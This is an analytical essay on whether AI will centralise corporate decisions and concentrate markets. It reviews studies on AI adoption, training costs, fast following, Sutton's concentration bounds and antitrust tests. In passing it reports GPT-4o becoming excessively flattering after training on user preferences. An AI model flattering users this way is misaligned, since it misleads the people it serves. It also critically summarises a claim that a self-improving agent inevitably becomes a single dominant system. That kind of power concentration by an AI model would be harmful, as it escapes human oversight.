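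One of its examples is Mrs. Fields Cookies, which in the 1980s used software at headquarters to tell each shop when to mix dough, which varieties to bake and when to hand out free samples. The company's co-founder said managers were there to carry out the plan. Walmart began linking its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987, and by 1991 a system was generating each store's orders automatically. Over a longer period, the four largest American retailers increased their share of sales from less than 15 per cent in the 1970s to more than 40 per cent.

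These cases show that a company can centralise local decisions with much simpler software than today's AI. They do not show how common this was, and large retailers had other advantages, such as the power to negotiate lower prices with manufacturers. They also make the effect of AI harder to measure, because if a chain already ordered its stock centrally in 1991, finding that it still does so in 2026 is no evidence that AI moved the decision.

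### Do firms that invest in AI grow larger?

In *Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation* (2024), Babina, Fedyk and colleagues used 180 million job advertisements and the job histories of 535 million people to identify workers with AI skills. They then compared the growth of listed American firms outside the technology sector between 2010 and 2018. An increase of one standard deviation in a firm's share of AI workers was associated with 19.5 per cent higher sales and 18.1 per cent higher employment. The relationship was strongest among firms that were already large.

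Successful firms might hire more AI specialists simply because they have more money. Babina and colleagues therefore used the fact that some firms had long recruited from universities that happened to be strong in AI research. These firms could hire AI graduates more easily once demand rose, for reasons that had little to do with their own prospects. The growth in AI staff that came from these ties also predicted faster firm growth, which makes a causal effect more plausible.

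The evidence on concentration is weaker. Across 275 industries, a one-standard-deviation increase in AI investment was associated with a 1.4-percentage-point rise in the largest firm's share of sales among listed companies. This estimate controls for industry size and wages and is statistically significant only at the 10 per cent level. Babina and colleagues caution that industries investing in AI may differ from others in ways that also affect concentration.

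The study also found no improvement in productivity or operating costs. Firms grew by introducing more products, while their costs rose about as fast as their sales. If headquarters had been using AI to coordinate existing operations better, it would probably have gotten more output from the same resources. The study therefore supports the prediction that firms will grow, but gives little support to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's explanation for it.

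More recent data make the link with concentration look less stable. Firooz, Leduc and Liu (2026), in *Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?*, a draft from August 2026, measured AI investment by the share of job advertisements that ask for AI skills. They repeated the industry comparison for two periods:

| Change that goes with one standard deviation more AI hiring | 2010–2018 | 2019–2025 |
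|---|---|---|
| Largest firm's share of sales | +8.1 percentage points | +0.1 percentage points |
| Average markup (price relative to cost) | about +5% | about +4% |

The second-period estimate of 0.1 points is statistically indistinguishable from zero. AI adoption accelerated in those years, so a simple theory in which more AI means more concentration would have predicted a stronger relationship. With a standard error of 1.3 points, the estimate rules out another effect of 8 points but is compatible with the 1.4 points that Babina and colleagues found in their larger set of industries. The continued link with markups also suggests that AI has not made large firms less profitable.

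Firooz and colleagues explain the change with a model in which firms must pay a fixed cost to adopt AI. As AI becomes cheaper, the large firms that already use it expand, but smaller firms also start to use it and win back customers. Concentration rises until about 15 per cent of firms use AI and then falls. They put current American adoption at about 18 per cent and conclude that further adoption will probably reduce concentration.

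That conclusion is fragile because the model, when fitted to American data, produces an adoption rate of 15.2 per cent, almost exactly at the turning point. A small error could put the economy on either side. The model also cannot generate a monopoly, because it contains a continuum of firms, each too small to dominate the market. It can only show large firms gaining or losing ground as a group. Its firms have no local managers, so it cannot show what happens when AI takes over managers' decisions.

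The small firms that are supposed to reverse concentration still use AI much less than large ones. Indeed Hiring Lab, which judged adoption by job advertisements, found that the rate in the smallest third of firms rose from 0.3 to 1.3 per cent in six years. The rate in the largest third started higher but only doubled.

Any comparison by size also has to account for other differences between large and small firms. McElheran (2025) separates size from age, digital infrastructure, management practices and number of sites, because these tend to go together. A study that ignored them could attribute to AI growth that came from good management.

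### The case for dispersed decisions

In *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise*, Frey (2025) thinks Hayek's argument against central planning survives AI because the most valuable knowledge does not exist yet. A central planner can manage standard operations but does badly when nobody knows which technology will work. The Soviet Union put the first satellite into orbit but then fell behind in computing. Its centrally controlled electronics city, Zelenograd, could not match the many independent experiments of Silicon Valley. Silicon Valley also overtook the more hierarchical firms along Route 128 near Boston.

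Frey's Japanese example is closer to the question of AI in business. By 1980 Japanese car workers were 17 per cent more productive than American ones, and about two-thirds of Japanese research spending went on improving processes. Japan's coordinated system was excellent at refining known products, but it struggled when the most important innovations moved to software.

Frey mainly warns that centralisation would damage innovation, but it could still happen, because companies and governments often choose arrangements that harm them later. His argument bears on the forecast only if rivals can take advantage of the mistake. Where they can, centrally run firms should gain ground in stable industries, such as grocery distribution, and lose it where products change unpredictably. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also accept that turbulence favours local decisions, but they expect improving AI to reduce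 this advantage. The two views therefore imply different outcomes in fast-changing industries that have used capable AI for several years.

One part of Frey's evidence is out of date. He cited a score of about 5 per cent for large language models on ARC, a set of abstract reasoning puzzles, as a sign that making models bigger would not produce breakthroughs. In July 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation reported in *Claude Opus 5* that the model of that name had scored 97.5 per cent on the first version of the test. Developers changed their methods as well as the size of their models, so Frey could still be right about the value of experiment. But the low score no longer shows a limit on what a central system could do.

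In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a published comment on the chapter, Goldfarb questions where the hard-to-share knowledge is. In a franchise, headquarters often knows most about marketing and supply chains, while branches already follow a manual. If AI makes headquarters' expertise available to anyone, a café owner could forecast demand and manage stock without joining a chain. Goldfarb points to online marketplaces, where a platform supplies payments and logistics but thousands of sellers make their own business decisions.

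Brynjolfsson and Hitzig concede that this is possible, but think large gains from coordination would still favour centralisation. The disagreement is partly about which knowledge AI will copy more easily, and that could differ between industries. The local manager of a fast-food restaurant may know little that headquarters does not, while a building contractor may depend on what people notice at each site.

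Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has predicted companies worth a billion dollars with a single employee. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mention such companies as a possible continuation of the trend towards central control, while Goldfarb says they could equally represent radical decentralisation. Each company would be completely centralised internally, but ten thousand of them would spread decisions across the economy.

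British data give some support to the decentralisers. Bennett School's *More than plug and play* (2026) finds that among firms with several sites, those that leave product development to local teams are significantly more likely to adopt AI, even after allowing for management practices. It suggests this is because people close to the work can see where AI would be useful. However, the finding only concerns which firms adopt AI, and a firm might centralise after its local teams have shown what works. The study does show that researchers can use surveys to ask companies where they make their decisions.

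### Why adoption figures miss the decision

The best American adoption figures come from a supplement to a Census Bureau survey. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that 18 per cent of firms used AI in at least one business function between November 2025 and January 2026. Firms expected this to reach 22 per cent within six months. Among very large firms in information, finance and professional services, the adoption rate was already 50 to 60 per cent.

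None of this shows who makes the decisions. A shop manager who drafts advertisements with a chatbot and a chain whose central system sets every price both count as users. Among adopters, 45 per cent used AI in strategy, which might mean that AI chose where to open a branch or that it summarised a report for the person who chose. Two-thirds of firms said they used AI to assist with tasks, but it could be assisting a branch manager or the head office that overrules her.

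The measured adoption rate depends heavily on the method. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, surveyed nearly 750 executives and found that more than half of their firms had invested in AI. Indeed Hiring Lab counted only about 6 per cent of firms as adopters in late 2025, because it looked for AI terms in job advertisements. A forecaster who could choose between these figures after the event could declare the condition either met or unmet.

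Data on who uses AI within a company are a little more informative. Makridis, in *The Organizational Transmission of AI*, uses a Gallup panel of more than 30,000 American employees. By early 2026, the percentage who used AI frequently was in the low 40s among senior leaders and the low 20s among staff without managerial duties. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026) compares ChatGPT use across job functions and levels of seniority. Heavy use might help executives take over decisions from below, but they might also be using AI for routine tasks such as writing emails. Payment records, which JPMorganChase's *Understanding AI use by small businesses* uses to identify adopters, show that a firm has bought an AI service but not how much authority it gave the software.

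Organisation charts can mislead too. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that AI can reduce the number of management layers and leave each remaining manager with more people to supervise. But when a company removes its regional managers, its chart looks the same whether their decisions go up to headquarters or down to the branches.

### Counting delegated decisions

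A better indicator would be the share of ordinary business decisions that a central system makes without local approval. Purchasing, pricing and scheduling are good candidates because many firms make these decisions every day and keep electronic records of them.

| Decision | Counts as delegated to a central AI system | Records to check |
|---|---|---|
| Purchasing | The system orders a branch's stock and nobody at the branch has to approve it | Order logs showing who released each order |
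| Pricing | The system changes a branch's prices and the branch cannot stop the change beforehand | Price histories and user permissions |
| Scheduling | The system assigns shifts that take effect without the local manager's consent | Staff rotas and later changes to them |

Prices that people at headquarters set by hand do not count, and neither do decisions by an AI that each branch manager configures separately.

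Researchers should report the delegated share by number and by value, because a company that has handed over only its routine orders could otherwise appear to have handed over nearly everything. Suppose a chain's central system issues 9,000 of the month's 10,000 orders without local approval. The delegated share is 90 per cent by number, but only 60 per cent by value if the other 1,000 orders cover the Christmas range and make up 40 per cent of spending.

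Formal approval can hide a loss of control. A manager who must approve every order but changes only one in 500 has little real influence. *From Automation to Augmentation* (2026) uses the distinction between formal and real authority to suggest that employers ask whether front-line staff can act on an AI recommendation themselves, whether it goes to them or to a supervisor, and whether there is a procedure for disagreements between a person and the system. Researchers could also measure how often managers overrule the system. A low rate would be ambiguous, because managers may agree with the system's choices or may have learned that objecting causes trouble. To distinguish the two, a company could let a randomly chosen group of managers change orders without giving a reason and see whether they change many more than other managers do.

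Researchers could use such figures to test whether AI adoption within a firm predicts a shift of authority to the centre, which Brynjolfsson and Hitzig list as future work. They would need the delegated share from before and after the firm adopted AI, and a comparison with similar firms that had not adopted it. Mrs. Fields would already have scored highly on purchasing and scheduling in the 1980s, so only the change since then could be evidence about modern AI.

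Researchers would also have to choose the period and the firms without looking at the outcome. *Artificial Intelligence and Job Design* (2026) proposes that in a phase of "sustained centralization", more effective AI and more accumulated data will go with further centralisation and less autonomy for most workers. Researchers could test this if they identified the phase by, say, the amount of data a firm holds. If they identified it by decisions continuing to move to headquarters, the prediction of further centralisation would almost certainly hold.

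Company records may also fail to show that several firms share one decision-making system. If ten competing landlords let the same supplier's software set their rents, each would report that a central system made its pricing decisions, but a count of firms would still show ten competitors. Researchers therefore need to record who supplies and controls each system, and how many firms it makes decisions for.

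## Measuring whether competition rewards consolidation

The second condition of the monopoly forecast is that competition rewards consolidation. An analyst has to measure this separately from whether firms consolidate, because otherwise the forecast is true by definition. Suppose four insurers merge until only one is left. The analyst infers from the mergers that competition rewarded consolidation, and counts the case as a success for the forecast. If the insurers had stayed independent, the analyst would have inferred that the condition had failed and left the case out. Under that rule, every case that counts ends in monopoly, so the link between the condition and monopoly is always 1.

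To avoid circular reasoning, researchers need evidence other than market shares that size gives a firm an advantage. They can then recognize cases where size is an advantage but the market doesn't consolidate, as when the largest insurer has the lowest costs but loses customers through bad management, and cases where the market consolidates without that advantage, as when a government forces failing banks to merge.

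Three kinds of advantage matter most in the debate about AI: lower costs, better data from users, and research that speeds up further research.

### What a single firm saves

A natural monopoly requires that one firm can supply the whole output at a lower cost than several firms could, a condition economists call subadditivity. Suppose a developer spends $100 million to train a model and $10 to serve each customer for a year. With 10 million customers, a single developer spends $200 million. Two developers that split those customers equally spend $300 million in total, or 50 per cent more. With a billion customers, one developer spends $10.1 billion and two spend $10.2 billion in total, or about 1 per cent more.

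Costs are subadditive in both cases, so a yes-or-no test would classify both markets as natural monopolies. In the larger market, however, a second developer could make up the 1 per cent by being slightly better run or by offering a product some customers prefer. Measuring how much a second supplier adds to the total cost is therefore more informative. If F is the cost of training and cQ is the cost of serving the whole market, the second supplier raises the total by a fraction F/(F + cQ).

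Vipra and Korinek (2023) made an early case for natural monopoly in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*. Foundation models are large general-purpose models that other companies can adapt to their own uses. They pointed to the gap between training and running costs, and also observed that one company can make several models for different purposes more cheaply than several companies can. They concluded that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, while competition among less capable models would be intense.

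Goldstein and Salib reply that training costs look small relative to demand. They put the cost of training GPT-4 at roughly $100 million and cite speculation that GPT-5 cost about $1 billion. Serving ChatGPT's users may cost about $5 billion, and OpenAI expected revenue of more than $13 billion in 2025. On those figures, a second supplier would add one-sixth to the total cost, and four suppliers would spend $9 billion where one would spend $6 billion. The extra $3 billion is a substantial waste, but revenue of $13 billion could cover it, provided that competition did not push prices down to the cost of running the models.

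The result depends on which costs F includes. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that the leading developers are making large losses and attribute these mainly to investment in research and growth. If a developer has to keep investing like this just to keep up with its rivals, that spending is part of the fixed cost of being in the market, and F could be several times the price of one training run. Anyone using this measure should decide how to treat research spending before calculating the result.

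Goldstein and Salib also compare AI to a factory that makes ping-pong balls. Once the factory reaches capacity, a rival may be able to build the next one as cheaply as the owner could. The comparison works better for data centres than for models. A developer with twice as many customers needs more chips, but it can copy its trained model at almost no cost. A rival has to train its own model unless it can download a released one.

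In 2024 the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, published a fuller test, *Evaluating Natural Monopoly Conditions in the AI Foundation Model Market*, by Schmid, Sytsma and Shenk. The paper sets out general criteria for a natural monopoly, describes how developers produce foundation models, adapts the criteria to that process and applies them to the market as it stood. The criteria include economies of scale and scope, network effects, whether suppliers' products are alike, and sunk costs, which a firm cannot recover if it leaves the market. These costs discourage entry because an established firm that has already paid them has little reason to give way to a new rival.

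This approach avoids circularity, since a market with ten suppliers could meet all the criteria. But a list of criteria does not measure their combined effect, and one of the study's classifications now looks doubtful. The study treats the computing power used to run models as a less significant cost than training, whereas in Goldstein and Salib's figures running the models costs five times as much as the training run.

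The criterion about similar products is also hard to apply. Goldstein and Salib point out that some people find Claude's manner less frustrating than ChatGPT's, and that a customer may pay for both because one is better at mathematics and the other at programming. Such differences make it harder for one model to serve everyone. They are less of an obstacle to a single firm, which could sell several models with different strengths.

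### Advantages that feed on themselves

If a popular product collects more data, and the data improve it, popularity can lead to more popularity. How far this goes depends on the strength of each step. Suppose that 10 per cent more users give a developer enough extra data to attract another 3 per cent, who in turn attract another 0.9 per cent. The total gain approaches 10/(1 − 0.3), or about 14 per cent. The feedback makes the original advantage larger, but the advantage would grow without limit only if each round of new users attracted a round at least as large.

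Estimates of this multiplier would be much more useful than just knowing that feedback exists. The Institute for New Economic Thinking argues that public text is running out, which favours technology companies with a lot of data from their own users. Mercatus Center's *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?* argues that developers can get training data from open sources or buy it, so access to data does not currently keep new firms out. Both could be right if user data improve a model but other data are a good enough substitute.

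Goldstein and Salib think a change in training methods has weakened the feedback. Until late 2024, developers improved their models mostly by training them to predict ever larger amounts of human text. They now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a hard problem many times, software checks the answers, and training strengthens whatever produced the correct ones. Progress depends on engineers who can build good problems and reliable checks, and a company can hire them before it has any customers.

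More data from users can even make a model worse. Goldstein and Salib cite GPT-4o, which became excessively flattering in 2025 after OpenAI trained it too heavily on users' preferences. But they admit that user data could become important again when models learn physical work. A model might learn an electrician's job by watching through a camera and telling a person what to do, and a company with many such customers would have data from many more repairs than a newcomer.

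A developer could measure the effect directly by training two copies of a model, one with the past year's user data and one without, and asking customers to choose between their answers without knowing which is which. If customers hardly noticed the difference, user data could not be giving the leader much advantage. The experiment would be expensive for an outsider, but a competition authority could ask a developer for the results of similar comparisons it had already made.

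In Hadshar's argument, AI research could produce a stronger feedback loop, in which better AI does better research and the leader pulls away. In the course page *Winner Takes All?*, dmccreary (2026) points out that several forces work in the other direction, so the loop alone does not determine whether the leader pulls away.

A test of this claim has to distinguish a lead in time from a lead in capability. Suppose that a leader doubles the capability of its models in 12 months, again in the next 6 and again in the next 3, because each model speeds up work on the next. A follower goes through the same steps six months later, so it is always six months behind. But the leader's model is about 1.4 times as capable as the follower's after 12 months, twice as capable after 18 months and 2.8 times as capable after 21 months.

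Faster research can therefore widen the gap in capability without widening the gap in time. The gap in time grows only if the leader has something the follower will lack when it reaches the same stage, such as more chips bought with early profits. It shrinks if the leader's methods leak or the follower can learn from the leader's published models. Researchers should report both gaps, because customers who need the best model care about capability, while a follower deciding whether to stay in the market cares how soon it can sell an equally good product.

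*Old Moats for New Models* (2024) also suggests checking whether developers can keep control of the knowledge their innovations generate, and whether a newcomer needs specialised infrastructure or skills that established companies can withhold. Computing power is the most obvious example of such infrastructure in AI. A Wells Fargo report estimated in February 2024 that Nvidia had 98 per cent of the market for data-centre graphics chips. Nvidia's dominance favours one developer over the others only if Nvidia gives that developer better terms or earlier deliveries, which contracts and delivery dates could show.

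### Why fierce competition fits both theories

Vipra and Korinek wrote their first draft in September 2023, when GPT-4 had a clear technical lead. They changed their emphasis as the market changed. In the abstract of *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2024), the version they presented at a conference that April, they wrote of "a tendency towards concentration" instead of natural monopoly. By September 2024, fourteen companies had models that beat the original GPT-4 on a popular ranking. In *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024), which *Economic Policy* published in 2025, Korinek and Vipra called the difference from the previous year a "stark contrast" and described competition between the leading developers as fierce.

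They nevertheless kept the warning that economies of scale and scope could concentrate the market later. This is reasonable, because a natural monopoly can go through intense competition before one firm wins. Korinek and Vipra report that many observers thought the leading developers were barely covering their running costs in 2024. OpenAI had cut the price of a given amount of output by 92 per cent in less than 18 months. If prices stay that low, the weaker developers may eventually leave the market.

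Goldstein and Salib also expect fierce competition, but they expect it to last, so falling prices do little to show which view is right. According to *Artificial Intelligence markets recent developments and competition issues* (2026), an OECD index of quality-adjusted prices for language models fell by nearly 80 per cent between January 2024 and April 2026. This rules out a dominant firm already being able to keep prices high, but both sides would expect such a fall before any monopoly formed. Lower model prices may not make work done with AI cheaper, because AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, use far more text per task than chatbots do.

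Counting the leading firms also can't settle whether competition rewards consolidation. Goldstein and Salib describe a possible 2045 in which four leading AI companies each have $10 trillion in annual revenue. Because followers keep catching up, the four make profits of only about 1 per cent of revenue. This market would look highly concentrated if judged only by the number of companies, though none of them could raise its prices for long.

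The mechanisms do make different predictions about what happens when a rival leaves, or when a newcomer tries to enter:

| What to observe | If scale favours one firm | If fast following works |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of matching the leader's current model | Stays close to what the leader paid | Falls sharply within months |
| New developers near the frontier | Become rarer as training costs rise | Continue to appear |
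| Prices after a leading developer leaves | Rise and stay high | Rise briefly, then fall as others catch up |
| Effect of leaving out the leader's user data | Customers notice a worse model | Customers notice little difference |

The tests of what it costs to match an older model and of how user data affects competition could begin immediately, since neither requires waiting for a company to fail. The test of prices would take longer but give more direct evidence about market power.

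### Sutton's test of a lower limit

The economist John Sutton found a way to test a similar claim about consolidation. In *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), he argued that the effect of market growth on concentration depends on whether firms pay a fixed cost to enter or can win customers by spending more.

Suppose that entering a market costs σ and that customers spend S in total. In a simple model in which firms choose how much to produce, each of N identical firms earns S/N² before paying the cost of entry. New firms keep arriving until that profit only just covers σ, so

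N = √(S/σ).

If entry costs $1 billion, the market has room for four firms when customers spend $16 billion, ten when they spend $100 billion, and forty when they spend $1.6 trillion. The largest firm's share can shrink towards zero as the market grows, which supports Goldstein and Salib's point about comparing fixed costs with demand.

But firms may respond to a larger market by spending more on research or advertising. Sutton called these costs endogenous, because firms choose them as part of the competition. Firms must then spend more to stay in the market as it grows, so a larger market need not have more firms.

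In *Technology and Market Structure* (1998), Sutton gave a more general argument for a limit. Suppose the largest firm has a share s of total sales S. It cannot go on spending more than its revenue on development, so it spends at most sS. A newcomer considers spending k times as much to make a better product, which would bring it a profit of aS before it paid for development. Entry is worthwhile if aS is greater than k × sS. If the market has settled down and no such entry is worthwhile, then

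s ≥ a/k.

If a newcomer could earn 40 per cent of the market's sales by spending five times as much as the largest firm, the largest firm must have a share of at least 8 per cent, because otherwise it would be profitable to outspend it. The market's size, S, cancels out, so this minimum share is the same in a market a hundred times as large.

This shows which of Goldstein and Salib's arguments would weaken a tendency towards concentration in AI. Their observation that demand is large compared with training costs does not affect the limit. Fast following lowers the limit by reducing a, because the newcomer's better product earns high profits only until others match it. Their other technical argument is that a large increase in computing power yields only a modest improvement in a model, which increases k. If the newcomer had to spend a hundred times as much to earn its 40 per cent, the limit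 would be only 0.4 per cent.

Developers behave as if they were in an endogenous-cost market. The Institute for New Economic Thinking reports that the computing power used to train leading models has grown 4.1-fold a year for 15 years. Training costs have risen as revenue and investment have grown, so a forecast for a market ten times the size should not assume today's training costs.

Sutton tested his theory on 20 food and drink industries in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Britain and the United States. He separated industries that advertised little relative to their sales, such as salt, sugar and flour, from those that advertised heavily, such as breakfast cereal, soft drinks and pet food. He also estimated the cost of building an efficient plant in each industry and divided the size of each national market by that cost. He then compared the industries by the combined market share of their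 four largest firms.

The theory predicts only a minimum level of concentration, so Sutton estimated the lower bound of the data rather than fitting a line through the middle. In industries with little advertising, this minimum fell almost to zero as markets grew. In industries with heavy advertising, the four largest firms kept a combined share of at least about a fifth, however large the market was. A very large, heavily advertised market supplied by hundreds of small firms would have been evidence against the theory.

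Twenty industries across six countries is a small sample, and firms in concentrated industries may advertise more because there are few of them. Sutton therefore added detailed histories of the industries to check that spending had risen in the way his theory described. Paul Ellickson later applied the theory to American supermarkets in *Does Sutton Apply to Supermarkets?* (2007). He found that four to six chains took most of the sales in each regional market, large or small. Chains in larger markets had built bigger stores with more products, but they did not face more major competitors.

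Sutton's method avoids circularity because he classified industries by their advertising and setup costs before he examined their market shares. Researchers could do something similar with AI, comparing models for text, speech, images and video by research spending and market size. But they would have few cases, and the same companies compete in several of them. Comparisons between countries would work better for industries that use AI, where a regional insurer or haulier still has its own market.

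Even a successful test would support a weaker conclusion than the forecast requires. A minimum combined share of one fifth for four firms is far from monopoly, and the supermarket markets Ellickson studied have kept several competitors. Sutton's theory explains why a growing market might never fill with small firms, but a forecaster who expects a single winner must also explain why four or five large firms could not survive.

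### How long leads have lasted

The available measures mostly support fast following, though they track different things. One is LMSYS, a public ranking in which people choose the better of two models' answers. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and Anthropic briefly took first place a year later. Google DeepMind overtook OpenAI in August 2024, but OpenAI released an update and regained the lead within a week.

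By September 2024 the best models were ranked very close together. Korinek and Vipra calculate that OpenAI's model had about a 52 per cent chance of beating Google's on a given request, and a 57 per cent chance of beating Meta's, which was fifth. By their formula, the original GPT-4, then 18 months old, had about a 32 per cent chance of beating the new leader. Many of the requests were probably too easy to reveal a large difference in ability, so the ranking is better evidence that ordinary users could switch models than that the models were equally capable.

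The same ranking includes a successful newcomer, xAI. Elon Musk founded the company in March 2023, and its Grok-2 model was among the top three within 17 months. But Musk had unusual access to money and to the social network X, so his success shows that a newcomer with vast resources could enter, not that an ordinary start-up could.

Rankings of this kind also include only released models. A developer might keep its best model for its own research, and the lead could then appear to pass between companies while that developer was privately pulling ahead. This matters most for the claim about AI research, since the private model would be doing that research.

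Another measure is how far open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, lag behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, estimated in *How Far Behind Are Open Models?* (2024) that open models had matched earlier closed models after 5 to 22 months, depending on the benchmark. In October 2025 it put the average lag at about three months, using an index that combines many benchmarks. Because the methods differ, the lag may not have fallen as much as these figures suggest. In 2026, Goldstein and Salib put the lag at about six months.

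The cost of catching up has also fallen. In late 2024 DeepSeek reported that it had trained V3, a considerably better model than GPT-4, for just over $5 million, about a twentieth of what GPT-4 had cost. Critics object that this figure leaves out the research needed to discover the method. Goldstein and Salib answer that OpenAI's figure leaves out research too, and that other developers can now copy DeepSeek's method without repeating that research.

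Their comparison is less helpful for judging a six-month lag, because V3 came out about 21 months after GPT-4. Goldstein and Salib cite an estimate by Epoch AI researchers that better methods halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance every eight months. At that rate, matching a $100 million model would cost about $16 million after 21 months, so DeepSeek did better than the trend. Matching it after six months would still cost about $59 million, which means better training methods alone do not make it cheap to match the leader within half a year.

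The follower may instead settle for a slightly weaker model. In the early measurements that Goldstein and Salib cite, a model's prediction error falls slowly as computing power increases, with an exponent of about 0.05. At that rate, a developer using a tenth of the computing power would have an error only 12 per cent higher. Whether customers would accept the difference depends on the work. It might not matter for drafting emails, but in a long programming task a small increase in the rate of mistakes could make the whole result useless.

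A better measurement would therefore start with a list of tasks that customers pay for. For each task, researchers would record when the leading model first did it reliably, when a second developer's model did so, and how much the second developer spent. If the delay and the cost grew from one generation of models to the next, scale would be giving the leader a growing advantage. Steady or falling figures would support Goldstein and Salib.

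### Whether AI research widens the gap

The short lags Epoch AI found are some evidence against the idea that developers have already used AI to widen their lead. But they cannot rule it out, because a lag measured in months may stay the same while the gap in capability grows. The lags also come from years when people still did most of the research, so they are a poor test of what would happen if AI did nearly all of it.

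Developers' reports that AI has made their staff faster are not enough either. In a randomised trial by the evaluation organisation METR, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), 16 programmers worked on 246 tasks, with AI tools allowed on some and forbidden on others. The programmers believed the tools had made them about 20 per cent faster, but they took 19 per cent longer when the tools were allowed. The tools have improved a great deal since then, so the slowdown is weak evidence about current systems. The gap between the programmers' belief and their measured speed is still a reason to measure the speed of research directly instead of asking the researchers.

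Even a real increase in research speed would widen the leader's advantage only if competitors gained less. If every developer's research becomes twice as fast, a developer six months behind may reach the leader's current level in three months. A suitable test would compare the leader and its followers before and after each adopted similar research tools. It would also record each developer's computing power, because the effect of more chips could otherwise be mistaken for the effect of better AI.

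In the blog post *Godlike Causal Eventuality*, ninjahawk claims to show mathematically that wherever agents can recursively improve themselves, a single dominant agent is the "inevitable" long-run result, and that the winner is whichever agent first crosses a critical threshold of capability. The post accompanies ten simulation programs and a self-published paper, "Singleton Attractor", which makes a more careful claim. "Singleton Attractor" derives the dominance of a single system from a stated premise about self-improvement, and reports early evidence against that premise.

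The paper has not had the scrutiny of journal publication, and simulations can show only what follows from their assumptions, not whether real developers meet them. Still, the paper separates its premise from its conclusion and examines evidence about the premise alone, which makes it easier to test than the blog post. If the early evidence holds up, the derivation could be correct and still give no reason to expect a single dominant system.

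## Measuring monopoly

Anyone who wants to identify a monopoly has to choose a market, something to measure in it, a threshold and a period, and these choices can determine the result. According to the web-analytics company Similarweb, OpenAI's ChatGPT received about 87 per cent of visits to chatbot websites in January 2025 and about 65 per cent a year later. With a threshold of 70 per cent of visits, ChatGPT would have counted as a monopoly in January 2025 but not in January 2026.

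### Drawing the boundary of a market

Competition authorities often define a market by imagining that a single firm controls a group of products and asking whether it could profitably raise prices by a small but lasting amount. If so many buyers would leave that the increase would lose money, the group is too narrow, and the authority adds the products those buyers would switch to. The Department of Justice's *Market Definition*, part of the American merger guidelines, calls this the hypothetical monopolist test and gives 5 per cent as the usual increase.

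Suppose that 1,000 customers each pay $10 for access to a frontier model that costs $4 per customer to run. The imaginary monopolist makes a profit of $6,000. If it raises the price to $10.50, it earns $6.50 from each customer who stays, so it needs to keep at least 924 of them to increase its profit. If only 50 would leave, frontier models are a market of their own. If 150 would leave for cheaper models, the market has to include those models too.

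The test works best when prices are fairly steady, and AI prices have been falling fast. The OECD's quality-adjusted index fell by an average of about 6 per cent a month, so a 5 per cent increase would undo less than one month's fall. A monopolist could do more harm by cutting prices too slowly. If competition would have brought a $10 price down to $5 within a year and the monopolist charges $6, customers see a 40 per cent cut but pay 20 per cent more than they would have under competition. The Department of Justice allows for this by letting an investigator compare prices with those expected in future. But somebody then has to forecast prices under competition, and people who disagree about AI monopoly will probably disagree about that forecast too.

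Free products cause a different problem, because a 5 per cent increase in a price of zero is still zero. According to HSF Kramer's *A new EU market definition notice fit for new market realities* (2024), the European Commission has instead considered a small, lasting fall in quality for free digital services. For a free chatbot, this might be a lower limit on messages or slower answers. But there is no agreed unit for measuring a 5 per cent loss of quality, and users may not notice a gradual one. Models that anyone can download are only partly free, because users still pay for the computers that run them.

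The test can also go wrong when a monopoly already exists. A monopolist has usually raised its price until any further increase would drive too many customers away, so even poor substitutes look like competition. The American authorities may therefore start from the price that a more competitive market would have produced.

AI could also make markets look wider by making firms' products more alike. Turegeldinova, Amralinova and colleagues (2025) model this effect of generative AI in *AI as a Centripetal Technology*. Customers then switch more readily when one firm raises its price, so an authority may conclude that the market is broad. In the same model, AI raises the fixed cost of competing, so fewer firms can survive. The result is theoretical, but it means an investigator could find more substitutes in a market that is losing competitors.

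Whether a firm counts as a monopoly also depends on the region measured. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in mainland China. If one firm had 90 per cent of sales outside China, another had 90 per cent inside, and China accounted for 30 per cent of the world total, the larger firm would have only 63 per cent of world sales, even though most customers would face a near-monopoly.

American authorities accept that several market definitions, some broader than others, can be valid at once. This suits a regulator, who wants to catch harm wherever it occurs, but it would let a forecaster pick the narrowest market once the outcome is known. A market boundary can also separate one company's AI products. When Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) gave Google a special regulatory status in general search in October 2025, it included the AI summaries in Google's search results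 but left out Gemini, Google's chatbot.

### The Herfindahl-Hirschman index

Authorities usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of all firms' percentage market shares. It is close to zero in a market with thousands of tiny firms and reaches 10,000 when one firm has everything. For four firms with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent, it is

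40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000.

If the two smallest merge, three firms remain with shares of 40, 30 and 30 per cent, and the HHI rises to 3,400. The increase is always twice the product of the merging firms' shares, here 2 × 20 × 10 = 400.

Under the Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, American authorities presume that a merger harms competition if it raises the HHI by more than 100 points and leaves it above 1,800. They presume the same if the merger adds more than 100 points and creates a firm with over 30 per cent of the market. The merger in the example easily meets the first test and just misses the second. Companies can try to rebut either presumption.

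These thresholds, which the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) adopted in 2023, are still in force. The previous guidelines, from 2010, set the limits at 2,500 and 200 (Congressional Research Service, 2024). After the change of administration in 2025, the FTC announced that the 2023 guidelines remained in effect, and its chairman, Ferguson, told staff to expect no change until the agencies adopt revisions. Mondaq's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026), a legal review of the third quarter of 2026, still treats the thresholds as current.

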